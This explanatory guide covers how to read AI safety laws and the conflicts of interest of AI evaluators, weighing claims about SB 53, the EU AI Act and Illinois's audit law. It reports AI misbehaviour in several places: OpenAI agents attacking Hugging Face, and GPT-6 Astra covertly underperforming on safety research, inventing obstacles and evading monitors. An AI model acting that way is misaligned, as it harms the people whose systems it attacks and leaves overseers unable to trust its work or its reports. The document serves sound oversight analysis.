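An EU law opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs that give its reasons. The articles that follow contain the rules. Courts use recitals to interpret an unclear article, but a recital can't create a duty by itself. Recital 114 of the AI Act mentions independent external testing as one way to examine the most capable models. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models and to document adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), but it doesn't require outside testers. Someone who writes that the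 AI Act requires independent testing has probably cited the recital as if it were the article.

American statutes often begin with findings, which serve much the same purpose as recitals. The last finding in *California SB 53* (2025) states that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The Act's duties start in the next part, so this finding does not impose a legal duty of care, though a reader could mistake it for one.

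The digest, the summary printed at the head of a California bill, is even less reliable. In one copy of the California Legislature's *SB 53*, the digest refers to confidential reports about the risk from "internet use" of AI models, but the operative clause concerns internal use, meaning a company's use of its own models.

Guidance is a regulator's explanation of how it reads a law. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines that treat 10<sup>23</sup> training operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. That number is not in the AI Act, and EU courts don't have to accept it. A company would still be unwise to ignore the guidelines, because the Commission enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

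Guidance can become binding if a statute adopts it. Illinois will let developers comply with its Act by meeting a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has approved for the purpose. New York will offer a similar option for incident reports. A developer that chooses this option but fails to meet the federal guidance will break state law.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that don't must show this another way. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign, but the Act still applies to it. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* relays a claim that the Code requires signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. Without the word "signatories", that sentence would wrongly describe a duty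 on every provider.

*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by Gallagher for a watchdog group called the Midas Project, lists the Code beside SB 53 and the RAISE Act and then calls all three "these laws". The Code is not a law, but the slip is understandable because the state laws give voluntary documents legal force. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and "comply with" it. The developer largely chooses what the framework promises, but breaking those promises can then be illegal.

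Small differences in a law's wording matter. In California and Illinois, a developer's framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, such as danger thresholds and the security of model weights. In New York, it must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. Judging by the text alone, a vague framework would therefore be harder to defend in New York.

### Which companies, models and incidents do the laws cover?

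All three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The first threshold makes Anthropic's claim about training compute legally important. If most Claude models released in 2026 did use fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, they are not frontier models in any of the three states, and SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish anything about them on release. Outsiders can't tell which models these are. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, presuming that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses "systemic risk". That presumption brings extra duties, so a model may be covered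 in the EU but not in California.

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that definitions also explain why SB 53 did not apply to the year's most notorious incident, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", but losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

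The closest clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, and the behaviour must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI was testing hacking skill, not deception, so a lawyer could perhaps argue that the exclusion did not apply, but would still have to prove that the model deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and that this showed the required level of risk.

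*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made this request in August, having once opposed SB 53. A company's request does not change the statute, even if the press reports it widely.

### What must developers publish, and what do only regulators see?

| Law or code | Position in December 2026 | Developers publish | Only the regulator receives | False statements |
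|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Framework; a report with each new frontier model | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Bans materially false or misleading ones about catastrophic risk or the framework |
| RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California |
| SB 315 | In force from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | As in California, plus an audit summary and redacted audit report | As in California | As in California |
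| EU AI Act | General-purpose duties apply since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Summary of training content | Technical documents on request; serious incident reports | Fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The full versions | No penalty of its own |

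The European Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, so anyone relying on an article of the Act should read the current consolidated text rather than the 2024 original.

Under the state laws, the report that comes with a new model can be part of its system card. A smaller frontier developer has to give only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large one must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. None of the three statutes requires the details needed to repeat a test, such as the prompts or the number of attempts, so a system card may satisfy the law and still be impossible to check. Illinois will require the summaries to be machine-readable so that claims about models are easier to verify.

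Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must normally keep the original for five years and describe what kind of information they removed and why, so unexplained gaps in a published report are worth questioning.

Large developers also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries and incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services in California, an office within the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the emergency management agency in Illinois. California allows 15 days for an incident report, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). All three states require notice within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

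These documents are exempt from public records requests. The United States Studies Centre is therefore also wrong to say that severe incidents must be "disclosed to the public". New York will publish anonymised totals from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. Until such figures appear, a reader can infer almost nothing about whether incidents happened from the absence of public incident reports.

The ban on false statements is the part of these laws most relevant to tracing claims. It covers what a frontier developer tells anyone about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, and what a large developer says about following its own framework. Amodei's announcement of a delayed training run could plausibly fall under it. The ban makes an outright lie a little less likely, though Gallagher doubts that a $1 million fine would deter companies valued in the hundreds of billions.

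The ban exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. It applies to smaller frontier developers too, but the penalty clauses apply only to large ones. The EU's rule covers only information supplied to the Commission on request, so misleading the public in a white paper would be illegal only if it broke another law.

### "Illinois requires AI safety audits"

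Descriptions of what Illinois's SB 315 requires appeared as soon as Governor JB Pritzker signed it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes Illinois as the first state to require independent "safety audits of frontier AI models". The Daily Herald reported that the law concerns models that generate more than $500 million. Both descriptions differ from the official text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Public Act 104-0538).

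Law firms disagree on when Pritzker signed the Act. Morrison Foerster gives 6 July 2026, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives 7 July. The Daily Herald reports that he signed it on a Monday, which fits the 6th. The discrepancy doesn't matter here, because either way the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and its audit duty on 1 January 2028. Until the audit duty takes effect, it is inaccurate to say in the present tense that the Act "requires" audits. A company that becomes a large developer after that date will have 90 days before the duty applies.

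The $500 million is the annual revenue of the developer and its affiliates from all sources, not only from the model. This could matter for a company that earns most of its money from another business, such as advertising or cloud computing. The developer must also have trained a model above the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold.

Auditors must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the Act on frameworks and disclosure, describe any material deviations, and assess its internal controls. The Act doesn't require them to decide whether a model is safe. The same section obliges a developer to follow its own framework and forbids false statements about risk, so the audit covers more than paperwork. But if the framework commits the developer to little, there is little to comply with. Gallagher makes this objection about Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which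 she considers thin enough for the company to pass an audit easily.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. Many accounts mention only the summary, although the redacted copy should be more useful because it has to cover the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. State officials are also entitled only to a redacted version, whereas the New York bill would give officials there the right to inspect the full report.

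The Act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so the first summaries could appear well after January 2028. Only the state's Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to have an audit. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

The claim would be accurate if it read, "From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance with the state's AI safety law, and to publish a summary and a redacted report."

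The proposed federal FRONTIER Act goes further. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) describes it as a bipartisan bill to create licensed "Independent Verification Organizations". These would judge whether a company's framework keeps catastrophic risk within acceptable limits, whereas an Illinois auditor checks whether the company followed its framework and met the section's other requirements. The federal test would answer Gallagher's objection, but it would be much harder to apply because experts don't yet agree on how to measure some of these risks.

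The proposal is a bill, so it creates no duties, and Freedman and Hadfield wrote to win support for it. Anyone citing the proposal should read the bill's text, since sponsors often rewrite a bill before a vote. If Congress passed it, Illinois could accept compliance with the federal law in place of compliance with its own, provided the federal requirements were at least roughly equivalent. The White House's March 2026 recommendation that Congress override state AI laws, which Gallagher mentions, also has no legal effect on those laws.

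### Did OpenAI break SB 53?

In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, the framework required a High model to have safeguards against misalignment, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

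OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It argued that the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and its staff's judgement. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had no definitive way to measure such autonomy.

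Several outsiders, including a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, found the wording clear and thought OpenAI had ignored it. After publishing Nolan's article, Fortune rewrote the headline to show that OpenAI disputed the allegation and moved the company's denial higher in the story.

To write that OpenAI broke the law, a reader would have to establish each of the following.

| What must be true | The evidence |
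|---|---|
| SB 53 was in force and covered OpenAI | It had been in force for about five weeks, and OpenAI's revenue is far above the threshold |
| It covered this model | OpenAI's reported reply did not dispute this, but proof would require the training compute |
| The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's framework for the purposes of SB 53 | Both sides argued as if it were |
| The framework required the safeguards | Disputed |
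| OpenAI did not have them in place | The Midas Project inferred this from OpenAI's published safety report |
| A court has found a violation | No such ruling is publicly known |

The third row is easy to overlook. Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with SB 53, so breaking a promise in its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically violate the law.

The fourth row matters most. If the safeguards were required for every model rated High, OpenAI's view of GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy is irrelevant. If they were required only for autonomous models, the question is whether OpenAI's indirect tests were good enough. A reader can resolve much of this by comparing the framework's exact wording with the safety report, and should give more weight to the framework, because OpenAI wrote its clarification with the release already in mind. A court might still interpret an unclear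 sentence in the company's favour.

A company such as OpenAI could violate SB 53 by misreading its own framework in good faith. The exception for honest and reasonable statements applies to the ban on false statements. The penalty clause lists failure to comply with a framework separately and has no such exception, although the size of a fine depends on how serious the violation was.

Only California's Attorney General can sue to collect SB 53's civil penalties. When Nolan asked, the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. No lawsuit, penalty or official finding over GPT-5.3-Codex had become public by early December 2026. This does not show that OpenAI complied, since officials may be investigating privately or may have chosen to work on something else.

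Two later official documents about OpenAI are easy to mistake for findings about GPT-5.3-Codex, but neither is one. In a letter of 4 August about the Hugging Face attack, State attorneys general (2026) wrote that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law", and mentioned consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. This is an allegation, though it carries more weight than one from a campaign group. At the end of September, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a compulsory demand for information. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) links the subpoena to a formal investigation of the attack.

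Readers who search for the case may also find *California's AI Safety Law Gets Its First Test Case* (Moynihan, 2026), which describes a 23-page complaint with 14 exhibits delivered to Attorney General Maria Ramirez. California has no Attorney General by that name, and the page's web address contains "synthetic-site". None of the page's details deserve trust, although its precise numbers make it look well researched.

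The Midas Project made a second allegation in September, after OpenAI released its Astra models. It alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publish, including for loss of control, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. This claim is easier to check from outside than the one about safeguards, because anyone can look for a published document. A reader would need to find the commitment, then search both the system cards and OpenAI's website, since SB 53 lets a company put the required summaries in a larger document. If the assessments are in neither place, a writer can fairly say that OpenAI had not published them by a given date. A court would still have to decide whether the omission broke the law.

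## What do declared interests tell a reader, and what do they leave out?

In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI stood to lose money and reputation if it had broken the law, while the Midas Project, a watchdog, stood to gain attention by catching it. Both had a conflict of interest, a tie that could bias an author's judgement, though an author who has one may still write nothing false.

Authors often declare such ties, but they write the declarations themselves and usually include only the ties that a form or policy covers.

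### The forms an interest can take

Payment is the most familiar kind of declared interest. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, but refuses any fee that depends on the outcome. This removes the most obvious incentive to favour a particular result, though an evaluator on a fixed fee may still want the client to hire it again.

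The people who write a system card work for the developer, and many of them own shares in it, so a finding that delays a release could cost them money. System cards rarely mention this conflict of interest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a stricter standard for outside evaluators, who shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

Evaluators also accept free computing credits to use a company's models. They depend on future access, and a company that dislikes one report can decline to cooperate with the next. Since staff move between AI companies and evaluation groups, an evaluator may be assessing a former or future employer.

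Commitment to a cause is harder to declare on a form. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics had attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much of the work on catastrophic risks from AI. People who have built careers on the belief that AI is dangerous may be too ready to find danger. But Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects to the same ties because some of the movement's donors have also invested in AI companies, which would bias evaluators towards reassuring findings. A reader who knows only that an evaluator has these ties can't tell which kind of bias to expect.

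Friendship can matter too. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

### Where evaluators declare their interests

Medical journals usually print a declaration of interests with each article. System cards and company white papers seldom have one, perhaps because the company's name on the cover makes the main interest obvious. Evaluators tend to publish a standing policy on their websites and add details to individual reports. These policies differ a good deal, for example between METR, Apollo Research and a third evaluator. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, is the most specific about money.

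| | METR | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment from developers | None accepted | Allowed if disclosed, but no paid evaluations so far | Normally a market-rate fee |
| Free credits | Uses "significant" amounts | Allowed, and disclosed in the research that uses them | Not covered in its published norms |
| Gifts from developers' employees | Refused | 38% of revenue in 2025 | Not covered in its published norms |
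| Staff with a financial interest | Mitigates conflicts or discloses them | Stand aside if the interest is significant | Stand aside |

Transluce's 38% consists of 32% from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all donated without conditions. Transluce could also have truthfully written "we receive no money from AI companies" that year, but that statement would have left out these donations. Transluce counts a donor as a developer's employee only if the donor worked there when making the gift, so the 38% would not include someone who left Anthropic with a large shareholding and donated a month later.

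METR avoids this problem by refusing donations that employees of leading AI companies make or direct. It also lists many of its funders, including Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but not what those funders own. When Anthropic announced its first large investment round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Eric Schmidt as a participant. Tallinn is the main source of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. This is not evidence that either has tried to influence METR, and they may have sold their shares since. But a reader would have to compare METR's list with Anthropic's announcement to notice the connection.

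### What the checklists miss

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Its conflict-of-interest checklist includes an item on whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out how much that wording leaves out. Someone who left the company last month can answer "No", and so can someone with a job offer from it. During METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist entry was still "No", which was accurate. By contrast, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

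Bak-Coleman's link for the job talks leads to METR's own disclosures page, so METR seems to have volunteered this fact, which the checklist didn't require. That is to METR's credit. A less candid evaluator could have filled in the same form correctly and disclosed nothing more, which is a good reason to read the free text around a checklist.

Assessors' ties to a developer's competitors are another weak point. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire, an AI research company, would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose that stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI.

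Asking about each kind of interest separately can also hide the size of a relationship. MIT's policy on research conflicts (2017) defines an aggregate of pay, sponsored travel and equity from a single source. An evaluator might regard a small consulting fee, a few flights and some shares as trivial individually, even though their total is significant.

### Does funding change the findings?

The best evidence comes from medicine. The 2017 update of *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that each compared drug or device studies with and without industry sponsorship. Sponsored studies reported favourable results on effectiveness about 1.27 times as often as the others, and favourable overall conclusions about 1.34 times as often. If half of the independent studies reported favourable results on effectiveness, one would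 expect about 64% of the sponsored ones to do so.

The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks for bias, and did better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers unaware of who received which treatment). Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks can't explain the difference. Sponsors may compare their product with a weak alternative, choose favourable outcomes to measure, or leave disappointing studies unpublished. Part of the difference could also arise without bias, since companies have good reason to run trials on the products most likely to work.

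The earlier comparison of industry-supported meta-analyses found sponsors' influence mainly in the recommendations. Lundh's review found it in the results as well, which is somewhat worse news for readers of system cards. A developer's test scores can be accurate and still reflect a choice of tests that favors its model.

AI research apparently has no counterpart to Lundh's review. The closest studies measure how common industry ties are and which subjects companies study. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla found that large technology companies had funded more than half of the computer science professors whose funding they could trace at four leading universities. They did not show that these professors reached different conclusions.

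*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, compared 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six universities. The companies' research increasingly focused on aligning and testing models before release, with less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. Companies may be studying what they know best. But if the people with the most data about deployed products publish little about the harm those products do, the literature can be misleading even if each paper is accurate.

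*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, provides more direct evidence of selective reporting. They studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. Meta privately tested 27 versions there before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good, chance alone would put the best score, on average, about two standard deviations above their true level, so publishing only that score would mislead readers even if it was reported accurately.

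Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta. The leaderboard's operators, who also had an interest, disputed parts of the analysis.

### Can disclosure make biased advice worse?

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked volunteers to estimate the value of the coins in a jar after seeing it only briefly and from a distance. Other volunteers examined the jar closely and advised them. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, others if it was high. When advisers earned more for high estimates, the researchers told some of the estimators how their adviser was paid.

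| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | About $16 | About $14 |
| High estimate, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| High estimate, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Disclosure made the estimators more sceptical, but not enough to offset the advisers' increased exaggeration, so the estimators made larger errors and earned less. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the scepticism they expect, or because they feel that a listener who has been fairly warned is responsible for what follows.

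Disclosure worked better under some conditions in later experiments. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Advisers turned it down more often when they knew it would be disclosed. In an earlier study with Cain, Sah and Loewenstein found that people sometimes follow advice they distrust because refusing would look like an accusation, but that this pressure was weaker when people could decide in private.

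People already read evaluators' reports in private, so that last problem should be small. Evaluators also have reputations to protect, unlike students giving advice about a jar of coins. The 2014 result seems more useful for AI, because evaluators can avoid many of their conflicts. Having to publish a figure like Transluce's 38% every year might persuade some organisations to look for other donors. Disclosure can do much less to reduce dependence on access, because no one can evaluate confidential systems without it.

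### METR's declaration about the OpenAI investigation

METR's report on the Hugging Face attack has an unusually full declaration, but most of it is in footnotes. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free credits, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth.

These credits differ from a fee because METR couldn't spend them on salaries. It used them to run the AI agents that read the transcripts. But the $400,000 was probably one of the largest costs of an investigation by three people, and the company under investigation covered it. It is true that METR took no money from OpenAI, but that doesn't mean OpenAI contributed nothing to the cost.

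In another, more revealing footnote, METR writes that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. These concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though METR still stands by its substantive claims and conclusions.

From this disclosure, a reader can infer the likely direction of any bias and where to look for it. The pressure was to be gentle with OpenAI, and it affected wording and emphasis. The count of 700 agents is therefore less suspect than the remark that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". METR may sincerely believe that, but it also had an incentive to say it. The footnote doesn't identify which passages changed, and OpenAI could also redact the text, so outsiders can't reconstruct a less diplomatic version.

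Bak-Coleman quotes a test that METR uses for conflicts of interest among its own staff. Staff should write down the full details of a conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. A reasonable outsider who read this footnote would probably have materially less trust in the report's tone, but not in its main counts.

### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

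A declaration can also come too late. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. The models available at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%. On the same day, Epoch updated the FrontierMath paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support, which earlier versions had not mentioned.

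In January 2025 a LessWrong user pointed out the change and wrote that many of the mathematicians who had contributed problems did not know about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the group had made a mistake by not being more open. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, apart from a set that Epoch held back for independent testing. Epoch and OpenAI had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the material.

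OpenAI had paid for the test and seen most of the answers, and it was announcing its own score. These facts don't prove that it cheated. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but that was a different version of the model, probably with less computing power, and the set of problems had also changed. The comparison therefore can't show whether the original 25% was fair.

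A reader who looked for a declaration in November would have found none and reasonably concluded that there was nothing to declare. Contracts can forbid disclosure, so silence about funding is weak evidence of independence. A direct statement such as "no AI company funded this work" is stronger evidence, because it would be a lie if it were false. The changed acknowledgement is also a reason to compare versions of a paper, as with a safety policy.

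### The asterisks in the International AI Safety Report

A review of the evidence can reflect the interests of the people or companies behind the studies it cites. To address this, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) marks "industry-affiliated references" with an asterisk. These are works published by a for-profit AI company, or works with more than half of their authors affiliated with one.

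The rule is clear and easy to apply, but it covers only affiliation. A university study that a company paid for gets no asterisk. METR's research on how long a task AI can complete doesn't get one, even though METR uses free credits from developers. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has no asterisk either, because the rule doesn't cover campaign groups.

The marking is also incomplete by its own standard. System cards from OpenAI and Anthropic have asterisks. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, has none, although six of its eight authors gave Google as their affiliation. The paper on AlphaFold 3, a system for predicting the structure of biological molecules, is also unmarked, though nearly all its authors worked for Google DeepMind or its sister company Isomorphic Labs. Both papers appeared in a journal or conference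 volume, so whoever compiled the list may have checked the publisher but not the authors' affiliations.

These two papers have little to do with safety practices, so the omissions hardly affect the report's conclusions. But the omissions do make a missing asterisk poor evidence that there is no industry tie, although an asterisk is still good evidence of one.

### Critics and would-be auditors

Groups that monitor AI companies also have something to gain. Bad grades for companies help the Future of Life Institute's campaign for stronger action on AI risks, and a watchdog that never finds a violation will struggle to raise money. Critics of evaluators deserve the same scrutiny. Bak-Coleman discloses having used AI extensively to prepare the chart of funding ties, during a round of job applications, and invites corrections. This disclosure is useful because it gives readers a reason to check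 the individual links before repeating them.

Proposals for auditing need particular care, since the people who know most about the subject often work for organisations that could be paid to do it. The affiliations listed on the first page of Brundage and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* include the evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, as well as UL Solutions, a large testing and certification company, and the AI Underwriting Company, which works on insurance for AI. Brundage and colleagues recommend rapid growth in the number of audit providers. They also want governments to require AI companies to have explicit insurance for AI risks when bidding for public contracts. Both measures could bring business to some of the authors' employers.

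Other recommendations would constrain auditors. Brundage and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people moving between AI companies and auditors, and an official body to supervise auditors. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. A group interested only in selling audits would probably not have asked for all this. Brundage and colleagues might still overestimate how much good audits do, so a reader should look for evidence on audits' benefits from people who don't provide them.

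The AI Evaluator Forum has a similar interest. Its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, calls on all leading AI companies to embed evaluators, work that the forum's members do. The letter also asks that these evaluators have no other significant business with the companies. This protection is sensible, but it also favours specialist non-profits over large consulting firms.

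### A reason to check, not a refutation

Readers who find a declared interest may stop there without checking the quality of the work. In a 2012 experiment, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues showed 269 doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and funding source. The doctors trusted a trial less, and were less willing to prescribe the drug, when the summary named a drug company as the funder, whether the trial was rigorous or poor.

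Given Lundh's results, it is reasonable to discount a trial somewhat because of its funder. But if the trial is rigorous and its methods are published, readers can judge it better by those methods. The same is true of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Cohere's rivalry with Meta is a reason to check whether Meta really tested 27 versions, but once someone has confirmed the number, the rivalry is no longer a reason to doubt it.

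Gyges says METR can't meaningfully check Anthropic, partly because of the social ties that METR disclosed. This may be a good argument against relying on METR alone, but it doesn't show that any particular METR finding is wrong. Someone who rejected the figure of 700 agents because of METR's ties to AI companies would have to explain why those ties would lead it to publish such an embarrassing number.

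It helps to ask what a declared interest could have changed. A funder who chooses the questions may distort what gets studied, even if every answer is right. An evaluator who fears losing access may soften the wording, and an author who owns shares in the company may underestimate the remaining risk. Each possibility needs a different check, and the interest matters most when no check is possible, as with many claims about events inside a company.

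### Admissions against interest

People seldom invent facts that damage themselves. For this reason, American courts make an exception to the rule against hearsay. They can admit an absent person's statement if it was so contrary to that person's interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true. The same reasoning applies to companies.

OpenAI made such an admission in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on 4 November 2026. Staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles while helping with safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as research to make AI more capable, and it did not reveal that it was holding back. An older model, GPT-5.6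 Sol, showed essentially no gap. OpenAI added that its monitoring systems had mostly missed the behaviour and that it had not found the exact cause.

OpenAI has little apparent reason to make this up. The finding suggests that one of its leading models can quietly do worse work on the research meant to keep such models safe, and that the company's monitors can't be relied on to detect it. A reader can therefore trust OpenAI's report that the problem exists more than they could trust a report that it had found no gap.

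Other parts of the report warrant less confidence. The fall from 16% to 10% is OpenAI's own measurement, and other tasks might give a larger or smaller gap. OpenAI also linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts, and said that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. That explanation may be correct, but it needs separate evidence because it is more flattering to OpenAI than the explanation that its model sabotages its work.

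Publishing bad news first helps a company's reputation for candour and lets it choose the framing. An admission also does a company little harm if everyone can already see the problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that when Anthropic announced it would pay Accenture to evaluate it, the company conceded that pooled or government funding would be better. Any critic would quickly have made the same point. OpenAI gave up more by publishing its report, because outsiders might not have discovered the gap for a long time, if at all.

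## How independent are the assessors whom companies let in?

For claims about events inside a company, such as GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research, the best source is usually an assessor who has seen the company's records but doesn't work for it. Several AI companies gave such assessors much more access in 2026. The companies also set conditions on what the assessors could see and publish, and readers need to know those conditions to judge the findings.

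### Questions to ask about an assessment

*Audit Cards* (2025) points out that every evaluation of an AI system happens in a particular context, so readers need to know more than the technical quality of the test. Six questions cover most of the rest.

1. Who chose the assessor?
2. Who decided what the assessor would examine?
3. What did the assessor see, and who selected it?
4. How long did the assessor have?
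5. Who could redact or block the report, and could the assessor describe what was missing?
6. Did the assessor test the company's own claims?

Companies usually choose whether to take part in an assessment. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer, including every report on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI and Anthropic could each have declined to take part, though a partnership doesn't make a finding wrong.

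Short access can make a result almost uninformative. Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, and could read the model's written reasoning on only two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, 41% to 51% of Astra's samples included a remark that it might be in a test, and Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Quoting only the 0.17% wrongly implies that Apollo reached a favourable conclusion.

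A company may also control the final text. METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before publishing its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and it disclosed this at the top of the post. Readers cannot tell whether METR would have written something harsher without the review.

An assessor can do careful work without checking any of the company's claims, so it is easy to forget to ask whether they did. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as tests that "confirm or provide additional evidence to claims" about safety, and says they should also protect against blind spots. An assessment that could only confirm a claim would be worth little, so it helps to look for a finding the company would not have welcomed.

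### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which produced the figure of 700 agents, is a good case because the investigators wrote down their terms in detail. OpenAI brought in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

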